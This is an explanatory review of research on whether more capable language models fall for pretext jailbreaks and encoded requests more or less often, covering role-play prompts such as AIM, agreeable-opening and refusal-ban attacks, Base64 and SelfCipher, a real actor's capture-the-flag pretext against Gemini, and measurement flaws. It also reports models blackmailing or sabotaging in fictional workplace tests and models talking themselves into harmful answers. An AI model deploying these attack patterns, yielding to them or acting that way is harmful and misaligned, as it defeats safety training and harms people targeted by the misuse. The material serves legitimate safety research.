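# Whether more capable language models resist or succumb more to pretext-based attacks

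## What a pretext attack is and how its success is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse certain requests, including those for help with fraud, weapons or break-ins. In a pretext attack, the attacker lies to the model about who is asking, why, or in what setting, so that a request it would otherwise refuse looks acceptable.

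Researchers disagree about whether more capable models fall for such stories less often or more often, and there are serious results on both sides. A more capable model ought to notice when a story is inconsistent. But in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government, wrote that it might have expected more capable systems to resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, but had not yet seen strong evidence of this. Other researchers have found that persuasion and coded messages worked better on stronger models than on weaker ones, which makes sense because a model cannot act on a message or an argument it doesn't understand. Researchers also disagree partly because they define capability and a successful attack differently.

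### How models learn to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents, and it picks up languages, facts, programming and even ciphers. Instruction training then teaches it to do what a user asks, and safety training later teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is any input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

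In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who wants an on-topic answer to a forbidden request P and submits a modified request P′ instead. In a pretext attack, P′ is P plus a false story. The paper attributes successful jailbreaks to two causes. One is competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions or continue text overrides its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that safety training never covered.

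### Three things to lie about

One test request in *Jailbroken* is to name the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. An attacker can lie about who is asking, by claiming to work for the town's road department, or about the purpose, by claiming to be finding out how thieves do it so that the town can fit stronger posts. The attacker can also lie about the setting, by claiming that the question belongs to a short story about bored teenagers or to a simulation in which no real sign exists.

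Attackers outside the laboratory tell the same kinds of lie. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an actor with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised computer system. Gemini refused. The actor then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, a game in which security specialists practise breaking into computers, and Gemini supplied information that an intruder could use. The actor reused the story in later requests about phishing and exploiting particular software. An Iranian state group posed as a student finishing a university project, and at other times as someone writing a paper. Google's analysts add that the competition questions would have been benign from a real contestant. Whether a request is a pretext attack therefore depends on whether the sender's story is true, not on how it is worded.

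Researchers classify these lies differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families. It puts a false research purpose in the same family as role play and fiction, and an appeal to authority in a separate family of persuasion. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead groups claims about a real-world purpose with claims about the speaker, as reasons to comply, and separates both from fiction and simulation, which change the situation in which the model acts. Its scheme covers prompt injection, a related attack that overrides an application's or user's instructions and need not involve safety training, but the same distinction applies to jailbreaks. A success rate for "persuasion" can therefore include both a false job title and a false purpose in one study, but only the job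 title in another. Real attacks also mix methods, and the typical attack template in the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled drew on two of their six classes.

An encoded request hides its content instead of justifying it as a pretext does. The attacker writes the request in a cipher, an unusual script or some other odd form, and gives no excuse for it. Researchers study the two attacks together because both depend on what the model understands. An encoded request fails if the model cannot read it, while a pretext fails if the model understands the request well enough to recognize the pretext and refuses because of it.

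### From request to answer

An attack has to get through several stages. The model understands the request, judges the story, decides whether to comply, and gives an answer of some quality. For most purposes two numbers will do. The comprehension rate is the share of attack inputs that the model understands well enough to answer on topic. Compliance given comprehension is the share of those understood inputs that it answers harmfully. Then:

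**attack success rate = comprehension rate × compliance given comprehension**

This is the ordinary rule for the probability of two events in a row, and it holds as long as a model cannot give a harmful, on-topic answer to something it did not understand. The second factor combines the model's judgment of the story with its decision whether to answer. A model may believe the story and still refuse, or doubt it and answer anyway, so the success rate alone does not separate judgment from decision. The real-world harm of an attack also depends on the quality of the answer, which *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures separately.

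Suppose model A understands 40% of a set of encoded requests and complies with 80% of the ones it understands. Model B understands all of them and complies with half. Out of a hundred attacks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Not understood | 60 | 0 |
| Understood, refused | 8 | 50 |
| Understood, answered harmfully | 32 | 50 |

The attack succeeds 32% of the time against A and 50% of the time against B, although B has the better judgement. B would have to reduce its compliance from 50% to 32% just to match A. Suppose both models instead receive the same requests in plain English with a pretext attached, A understands all of them, and neither model's compliance changes. The attack then succeeds 80% of the time against A and still 50% against B, so A is now the more vulnerable model. These numbers are invented, but they show how one study can find that capability makes models more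 vulnerable and another can find that it makes them less so, with both studies correct.

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for a different attack, in which someone plants an instruction in a software project for a coding assistant to find. The success rate is the share of sessions in which the assistant opens the file containing the instruction, multiplied by the share of those sessions in which it obeys. From the least to the most modular projects, the share of sessions in which the assistant opened the file fell from 92% to 86%, while the share of those in which it obeyed fell from 48% to 31%. Measuring the two separately showed that most of the difference in success came from obedience.

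A refusal does not prove that a model understood the request, since a model may refuse a string of gibberish just because it looks suspicious. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reports that models answered disguised requests even when they could recover the meaning if asked to. Telling them to decode the text first raised refusals in eleven of fifteen comparisons. Many studies have no category for incomprehension, though Wei and colleagues label misunderstood attacks "unclear", together with off-topic answers.

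### Capability, and what travels with it

Capability means general ability, and researchers measure it mainly by a model's size (its number of parameters, or adjustable internal values), its score on a benchmark of standard questions, its generation (newer or older), or its reasoning effort (how much it works through before answering). These measures can rank the same models differently. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran 250 prompts on each of seven downloadable models, including plain requests, role play, hypothetical stories and encodings. Llama-3.2-3B gave way on 30.8% of the prompts and Llama-3-8B, which is older but larger, on 17.2%, so the more capable model did worse if capability is measured by generation and better if it is measured by size. Across all seven models, the larger ones tended to give way less (a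 rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate), but with so few models this pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The bigger problem in their results is Mistral-7B, which is close to Llama-3-8B in size and complied with 62% of prompts. It also answered 46% of the harmful requests presented without any disguise or story, while none of the other six models answered more than 4%. Because Mistral-7B often complies without being deceived, its score is weak evidence of how well it judges stories.

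Commercial models are hard to compare because they differ both in capability and in how much safety work their developers put in. The two often rise together, since a company's newest model tends to be both its most capable and its most heavily defended. For example, testers at the AI Security Institute timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for biological misuse. It took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Because stronger safeguards could explain the difference, these results alone don't show that more capable models are harder to fool.

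The AI Security Institute timed attacks on a single model and found that they took 10 minutes for requests outside biology and five hours for biological ones. The model's capability was the same in both cases, but the defences differed. Part of the defence may be outside the model, since some companies run separate monitoring programs that check only for particular kinds of misuse. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on effort and resources. When it compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their robustness in a public attack contest, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

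I don't think that last figure proves that capability has no effect on whether pretexts work. The contest tested AI agents against many kinds of attack, and differences in the safety work done on each model could hide a real effect in either direction. A clean test would hold safety training fixed and vary only capability, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial models.

### Counting successes

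Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" usually means the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, not the share of attacks that succeed, and that many studies count a request as a success if any one of several tries works. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

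The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison in which an earlier team reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but drew 392 responses per request with its own method and one with the rival. Repeating a request can produce a harmful answer even without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to the small model Llama 2-7B in their original wording. None succeeded when asked once, but when each was asked a hundred times, half produced at least one answer that an automated judge scored as harmful.

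Allowing many tries also makes differences between models harder to see. If an attack succeeds on 1% of tries against one model and 3% against another, the second model is three times as vulnerable per try. But after 392 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 98% against the first model and practically 100% against the second.

A person or, more often, a program then has to decide which answers count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such judges on eight attacks and three small models. The first judge checked only whether stock refusal phrases were absent, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model with written scoring instructions. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the first judge and 2.7% according to the third. When the team examined the answers chosen for one model, 31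 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The first judge had counted failures to understand the request as successful attacks, which makes weak models look less safe than they are.

The measured success of pretext attacks and related attacks also depends on the grader. An attack built on science fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language-model judge. Persuasion prompts, which reword harmful requests using techniques of human persuasion, scored 6.7% and 52.7%. The team had no independent human labels to determine which grader was right.

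Using one judge throughout does not solve this, because a judge can err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge labels as harmful 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, the measured rate is 60%, and the 14-point gap is due entirely to the judge's errors.

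Niloy and Rahaman measured attack success in two ways. A simple rule that looked for refusal phrases put the success rate at 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, while a language model that read the answers put the rates at 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule made the newer model look much easier to attack because it recognised refusals only when they contained straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B had written at least 49 of its refusals with curly ones. The language model's judgments have not yet been checked against human labels, and they count partly harmful answers as successes. Counting only fully harmful answers lowers the overall rate across the seven models from 29.1% to 2.6%.

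## Two explanations of why safety training fails, and what each predicts about scale

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. A larger model should still have the failures caused by competing objectives, and it may have more of those caused by mismatched generalization, because it can do more things that its safety training never covered. Pretexts mostly exploit competing objectives and ciphers mismatched generalization, so the same gain in capability could affect the two attacks differently.

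### Competing objectives

The goals of pretraining, instruction training and safety training usually don't conflict. For example, a model should answer someone who asks how to bake bread, and safety training doesn't discourage this. An attacker looks for a prompt that makes the goals conflict, so that refusing goes against what pretraining and instruction training rewarded.

In one of the simplest attacks in *Jailbroken*, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement and then answer a harmful question. The model writes the phrase because doing so is harmless and training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. It then has to continue from that phrase, and refusals rarely follow such openings in the documents it learned from, so it goes on to answer the question.

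This attack worked on 22% of harmful requests put to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting. Another attack, which forbids the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25% of requests, and on none when they reversed the rules to encourage apologies. The control prompts were much like the originals in form, which suggests that the attacks worked because they pressured the model not to refuse, not because the prompts were odd.

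Wei and colleagues trace the problem to what training optimises. Their example is InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built. Its training maximised, roughly:

**reward for preferred answers − β × drift from the earlier model + γ × skill at predicting pretraining text**

Developers choose the weights β and γ. The drift term discourages the model from changing too much, and the last term preserves what it learned in pretraining. A refusal may earn reward but still be penalized under the other two terms if the earlier model would hardly ever have refused at that point. All of these terms remain when the model has more parameters. The paper therefore questions whether scale can resolve the conflict, and suggests that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining itself.

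According to this argument, scale doesn't remove the conflict, but it could still help. Training scores a model over many prompts, and a model that can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse the harmful ones and still perform nearly as well on the rest. A larger model may be better at telling them apart. Wei and colleagues also report that the same principles of attack worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, although some prompts needed changes. That result is consistent with a larger model resisting somewhat better or no better, so we can't firmly predict from competing objectives alone how often pretexts will succeed on it.

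### Mismatched generalization

Gaps in safety training arise because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Wei and colleagues think it likely that large models learn Base64 from pretraining documents, and that safety training contains few or no requests written in it. Rare languages and unusual output formats may leave similar gaps. These gaps appear only once a model has the relevant ability, so a model that can't read Base64 needs no safety training for it.

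Scale can make this worse in two ways. A larger model can read more kinds of input, so developers have more to cover, and attackers can combine those kinds. Ten kinds make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the authors expect the number of vulnerabilities to grow much faster than the number of abilities. More safety data helps only if it covers the new combinations or teaches the model something that carries over to them.

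Wei and colleagues feared that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) prints the reasoning of a later model, o1, on a request written in ROT13. The model decodes the message, identifies it as an attempt to trick it, goes through the company's rules and refuses. OpenAI chose this example, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a new ability need not remain without a safeguard.

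### Where pretexts and ciphers fit

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) places the two explanations in different areas of the pretraining text. The examples that developers use to teach helpfulness and harmlessness cover part of that text. Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful answers overlap, and mismatched generalization arises where there are no such examples. The paper adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, in harmful areas with too few examples, where small changes of wording can get past the model's training.

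They classify harmful requests disguised as educational questions under competing objectives, along with invented scenarios and persuasion, and they classify ciphers and rare languages under mismatched generalization. They ran no experiment to check that each of these published attacks works for the reason they give.

Some pretexts probably belong in both classes. A model has likely seen safety examples in which someone claims to be writing a novel, but perhaps none set in an elaborate simulated world with its own laws. If the simulated world works only because safety training missed it, adding examples of it should fix the failure. But if it works because it makes helping look like the right thing to do, an attacker can get the same effect from a different story.

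Even the standard attacks are hard to classify. Wei and colleagues treat asking the model to open its reply agreeably as an example of competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues classify a similar attack, in which the attacker writes that opening into the model's reply, as mismatched generalization. In both attacks, the model continues a text that already sounds like consent.

### Both directions in one experiment

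Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's records of people attacking its models. The test was demanding because the companies had used requests like these in their safety work. The researchers then tried the three strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude with 317 more requests, which they had not looked at while designing the attacks. They labelled more than 5,500 responses by hand as refusals, harmful answers or unclear.

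The share of the 32 requests that produced a harmful answer varied greatly by attack:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (request as written) | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM, a role-play prompt shared online | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the wording of refusals | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Strongest combination, which includes Base64 | 3% | 94% | 81% |

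AIM, which gives the model an amoral character to play, succeeded less often against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5 Turbo. So did the three other role-play attacks in the study, one of which fell from a 66% success rate to 0%. The Base64 attack succeeded more often against GPT-4, and the strongest combination of attacks, which almost never worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo, almost always worked against GPT-4.

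GPT-4 gave more harmful answers to Base64-encoded requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, almost entirely because it understood more of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of them and failed a harmless control question in the same encoding. Of the roughly three remaining requests out of 32, it answered one harmfully and refused the others. GPT-4 gave no unclear answers and answered 11 of the 32 harmfully. Both models therefore gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests they understood, though three requests are too few to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate reliably.

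GPT-4 refused 94% of the requests in plain English and two thirds of them in Base64, so the encoding weakened the effect of its safety training but did not eliminate it. Mismatched generalization is better understood as a matter of degree, in which refusal carries over to new kinds of input, but less well than the ability to answer does.

All three models could understand AIM, so the change for that prompt came almost entirely from how often they complied. But OpenAI had also done more safety work on GPT-4, and reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That work may explain the fall from 97% to 75% as much as any improvement in judging stories does.

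Claude's 0% is even weaker evidence of judgement. The researchers also tested each attack with a harmless question, which asked for the name of a mythical creature, and Claude refused to answer it under AIM. It seems to have rejected that type of prompt regardless of the question inside. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role play. Three of the four role-play attacks never worked on it, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. GPT-4 did better on one of the other role-play prompts, refusing every harmful request but still answering the harmless question.

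Closing off role play did not make Claude safe, because an attacker who can try several methods needs only one that the developers missed. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the comparison got a harmful answer from Claude, and the same was true of both OpenAI models. On the 317 new requests, AIM still never worked on Claude, but at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded on 99% of them, compared with 96% for GPT-4.

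The authors acknowledge that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. They couldn't inspect the companies' training data or look inside the models, so they didn't know whether Base64 requests were absent from safety training. Their controls show which parts of a prompt matter, but those results might also fit other explanations.

### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. A filter built on a weaker model can't flag a Base64 request that it can't decode, and human reviewers have the same difficulty with disguised text. Attackers can also use the strong model's own abilities. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words in a request so that they could hide them. This attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of those to Claude,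 but only 9% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The case for parity is strongest for encoded requests, where a weak filter misses the content. A pretext is usually in plain language, which even a modest filter can read, but the filter must still weigh the story correctly. It also matters whether parity means that the safety mechanism has the model's abilities or that it uses them, because attacks still get through a model's own safety training, which has all of those abilities available.

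### The same safety data at two sizes

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, came closer to a fair comparison of sizes than commercial models allow. They took two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 that had been through pretraining only, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and gave both the same examples of helpful answers and refusals. They also trained a second pair to reason through each request under written guidelines before answering. The attack success rates were:

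| Attack | 8B, refusals | 70B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Role-play prompts from the web | 45.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher | 58.0% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past-tense rewording | 50.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion prompts | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |

With refusal training, the larger model was better at refusing plain requests and at resisting persuasion and past-tense rewording, but much worse at resisting role play. Self Cipher counts as role play here because it contains no real cipher. It tells the model that it and the user are communicating in code, then continues in ordinary language.

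This is some of the most direct evidence that size can make a model more vulnerable to false settings when the safety data stay the same. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the team adjusted all the parameters of the 8B model but trained the 70B model with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters and may have left more of the larger model's earlier behaviour in place.

When training included 800 harmful requests instead of 5,000, the 70B model was more vulnerable than the smaller model on every row of the table, including plain requests (11.0% for the 70B model against 7.5%). With 5,000, the 70B model was less vulnerable to plain requests, persuasion and past-tense rewording. But role play became more successful against both models, rising from 31.5% to 45.5% on the smaller and from 55.0% to 70.0% on the larger. The larger data set had six helpful examples for each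 harmful one, compared with about three in the smaller set. If the extra practice in following instructions caused the increase, competing objectives would explain it, though the team didn't test this.

Reasoning training removed most of the size difference. The larger model's disadvantage on role play disappeared, and both models resisted every attack better. In a further test, a second language model repeatedly rewrote each request, mostly by inventing roles and scenarios, and succeeded on 68% of requests to the 8B reasoning model and 58% to the 70B one. When the researchers added a guideline about recognising roles, the rates fell to 14% and 4%. The same guideline hardly helped the models trained only to refuse, whose rates stayed at 96% and 84%. This gives the idea of parity some support, since the larger model gained most once it was trained to use its abilities for safety.

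Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal-trained models already had the knowledge they needed. They sampled many answers to each attack and kept the safest. With 64 samples, the success rate of role-play attacks against the 8B model fell from 45.5% to 5.0%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 64 independent tries about 96% of the time. The test shows that the model could refuse, but not that it understood why it should. The gains from reasoning training are better evidence, although the reasoning examples came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and may have taught the smaller models something new.

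### Whether the model notices the harm

The mismatched generalization explanation suggests that a model fails to treat a disguised request as harmful, while under competing objectives the model may recognise the harm and help anyway. Researchers have looked for evidence of this difference in models' internal workings and in their written reasoning.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, recreated both failures in a small model trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with the text it applied to, and the combination determined whether the input was safe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". To create competing objectives, the researchers put a safe task and an unsafe one in the same input. To create mismatched generalization, they left some operations out of safety training but, for each one,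 included another with the same function.

Safety training changed the model's weights only slightly, and the change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, moving them into a separate group that the model refused. Successful attacks of both kinds stayed close to the safe inputs and hardly triggered the change, so the model processed them as if they were safe. The team found the same separation of safe from unsafe inputs in real Llama models. The two causes that Wei and colleagues describe may therefore be different routes to one internal failure. The cause an attack exploits also doesn't determine how strong the attack is. With one method of safety training, the most and least successful jailbreaks in the artificial setting both relied on competing objectives, with success rates of 97.2% and 31.5%.

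Models that reason in writing sometimes comply with harmful requests in a way that is hard to explain as a failure to notice the harm. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after further training in mathematics or programming, talked themselves into answering harmful requests. They supplied pretexts the user had never offered, supposing that the user might be curious or that the question was for fiction or education. This accounted for between 20% and 60% of successful attacks, depending on the model, and in more than 85% of these cases the model had correctly reasoned that the request was harmful.

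Wang and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of their method. An 8B model trained to reason, but not to review its reasoning, complied with role-play attacks 30.0% of the time, barely below the 31.5% for refusal training alone. In one case its output described the request as concerning, but it still complied because the prompt had asked for two answers in two characters. Training the model to score the safety of its own reasoning cut the rate to 11.0%, although it sometimes gave itself the lowest possible score and answered anyway. The rate fell to 4.5% only when training also required the final answer to follow from the score. At least for role play, recognising harm and acting on that recognition were separate skills.

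Earlier training can also keep influencing a model after it learns to reason about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used larger reasoning models to write examples of safe reasoning and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, and their internal states during those answers resembled those of the same models before the training. The researchers then drew eight answers to each request and kept the one least like the earlier model. This reduced attack success by an average of 28.2% on a set of role-play jailbreaks and by 31.3% and 35.4% on two broader sets, but it also somewhat reduced general ability. Training on examples from a larger, more capable model did not reliably make the smaller model safer.

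### Teaching rules, reasons and consistency

Developers have responded to mismatched generalization by trying to make safety training carry over to situations it didn't cover. OpenAI had a model answer requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, then removed the rules from the prompts and trained on the model's reasoning and answers. This taught the model the rules and how to apply them, whereas older methods left it to infer the rules from labelled examples.

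Anthropic found a coverage gap when its models began to use software tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional workplaces in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. These aren't jailbreaks, since no user asks for help with anything harmful, but the paper's explanation closely resembles mismatched generalization. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, and in the new setting the model fell back on its expectations from pretraining of how an AI in a dramatic story would act. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is relevant to pretexts because role play also asks the model to be someone else.

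Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasons to the examples reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well despite being nothing like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, targeted training had protected Claude v1.3 against role-play attacks but left it vulnerable to others.

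Anthropic has also tried something like Wei and colleagues' suggestion to teach values earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour, after pretraining but before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Early training can therefore change what a model learns from the same safety examples. However, the experiment studied values and misbehaviour in workplace tasks, and didn't measure resistance to false stories.

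A more direct approach is to train the model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs 100 harmful requests with versions rewritten as jailbreaks, and trains the model to refuse the rewritten version as it refuses the original. This suits encoded requests, since a cipher doesn't change what the user wants. Pretexts are harder to handle because the user's story is sometimes true. A real contestant in a hacking competition should get help that an intruder should not, and a model that learned to ignore every explanation would refuse both.

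## Encoded requests and the ability to understand them

An encoded request fails against a model that can't read it, because the model writes nonsense, answers some other question or refuses. When a new model can read a code its predecessor couldn't, the success rate for that code can only go up from zero, however good the new model's judgement is.

Much of the evidence that stronger models are easier to attack comes from encoded requests. If these attacks work better on stronger models only because those models are better at decoding the requests, the results are weak evidence about whether stronger models also fall for false stories more easily.

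### GPT-4 and the ciphers of 2023

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind, though the models it tested are now long out of date. The team sent harmful requests in several codes to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, covering 11 domains that included crime, insults and mental health. In ASCII, the standard numbering that computers use for English letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers 23.7% of the time on average across the domains, and GPT-4 did so 72.1% of the time. In Unicode, which also covers Chinese, the figures were 17.4% and 45.2%. The team concluded that more powerful models answer ciphers less safely.

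The researchers also checked how often each model understood the exchange. For each code, annotators read 50 replies to requests about crime and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo never gave a valid reply in Morse code, while GPT-4 gave one 86% of the time. In ASCII, the rates were 48% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100% for GPT-4.

Dividing the share of unsafe answers by the share of valid ones gives an estimate of compliance given comprehension. For the crime requests, it comes out as follows:

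| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid | Unsafe | Unsafe ÷ valid | GPT-4: valid | Unsafe | Unsafe ÷ valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (English) | 48% | 37.2% | 78% | 100% | 68.3% | 68% |
| UTF (Chinese) | 52% | 39.2% | 75% | 98% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Unicode (Chinese) | 72% | 26.6% | 37% | 98% | 10.7% | 11% |
| SelfCipher (English) | 100% | 38.2% | 38% | 96% | 70.9% | 74% |

When requests were encoded in ASCII, GPT-4 gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-3.5 Turbo complied more often with the requests it understood. In UTF, another way of storing characters, GPT-4 was clearly safer after adjusting for how well each model understood the requests. In Unicode, GPT-4 was safer even without that adjustment.

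These estimates are rough. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 24 valid ASCII replies out of 50, so its true rate of valid replies could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 61%. At the top of that range, its compliance would be about 60%, which is below GPT-4's 68%, so the ASCII row doesn't show which model judged better. The UTF row is more reliable, since the same calculation still puts GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 60%, above GPT-4's 47%. The requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo understood may also have differed from those it didn't. A fairer test would compare the two models only on requests that both understood.

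The bigger limitation is that the annotators checked validity in only one domain, crime. If the same validity rates held in every domain, the 11-domain ASCII averages would become 49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% for GPT-4, and the gap would shrink from 48 points to 23. To close it, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have to have understood only a third of the requests. Crime also seems unusual. In Unicode, GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo on crime but much less safe on average across all 11 domains. Comprehension therefore explains a good part of the gap between the models, but perhaps not all of it.

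### A false story about a code

The SelfCipher pretext, in the last row of the table, is a false claim to be speaking in code. Both GPT models understood it almost perfectly, yet GPT-4 complied nearly twice as often, so comprehension can't explain the difference. When Wang and colleagues later tried SelfCipher on their Llama models, the larger of the two refusal-trained models was also more vulnerable to it.

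The attack relied on both a false claim about a code and material that made harmful answers look normal. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-4 that the conversation would be in English instead, unsafe answers fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. When they kept the claim but removed the material, unsafe answers fell to 12.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.0% for GPT-4. With the material but not the claim, the rates were 3.5% and 1.0%. GPT-4 resisted each part better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it was much worse at resisting the two together.

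The real codes also depended on this material. When the researchers replaced it with harmless material, GPT-4's unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII and from 46.2% to 1.5% in UTF. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell only from 37.2% to 22.6% in ASCII and rose slightly in UTF, from 39.2% to 43.7%. GPT-4 was therefore by far the safer model when the surrounding material was harmless.

Changing the surrounding material helped the attack more than it should have if the code had simply hidden the harm from GPT-4. This doesn't fit well with the usual account of the study, in which GPT-4 complied because its safety training didn't cover ciphers. Yuan and colleagues themselves credit GPT-4's superior grasp of instructions, and a model that is better at following a conversation's lead will also follow a harmful lead further. Competing objectives probably explain much of the attack's success, although researchers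 usually cite it as an example of mismatched generalization.

Other models in the study show that a model can understand a code without answering unsafe requests written in it. Claude 2 gave valid replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none were unsafe. Falcon-Chat, which has 180 billion parameters, couldn't use ASCII but gave unsafe answers to 70% of the SelfCipher requests.

### What counts as understanding

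The division above depends on measuring comprehension accurately. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, labelled comprehension by hand for eight models, using harmful requests in which innocent words replaced the revealing ones. When the whole attack came in one message, GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the requests, GPT-4 77.1%, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B 93.5% each. GPT-4o understood only 52.2%, so comprehension didn't rise consistently with each generation. Across the models, the attack succeeded 21.0% of the time, or 28.7% counting only the requests that a model had understood.

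Some of these attacks also required the model to encode its answer. When the models understood the request, this requirement raised the success rate from 22.9% to 38.6%. But it also confused them about half the time, so the overall success rates were similar, at 20.2% for encoded answers and 21.7% for ordinary ones.

Gibbs and colleagues counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so they may have overstated comprehension and understated compliance given comprehension.

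*Recoverable but Unused* avoids this problem by testing comprehension without letting the model answer the request. Ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, had to pick the meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options. One kind of rewriting was Arabic in Latin letters, as many people type it online. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning 78.5% of the time, but when given the same kind of request as an ordinary prompt, it addressed the content only 6% of the time and mostly wrote about something else. A model may therefore be able to understand a request but not use that ability when it responds, and an attack depends on how the model responds.

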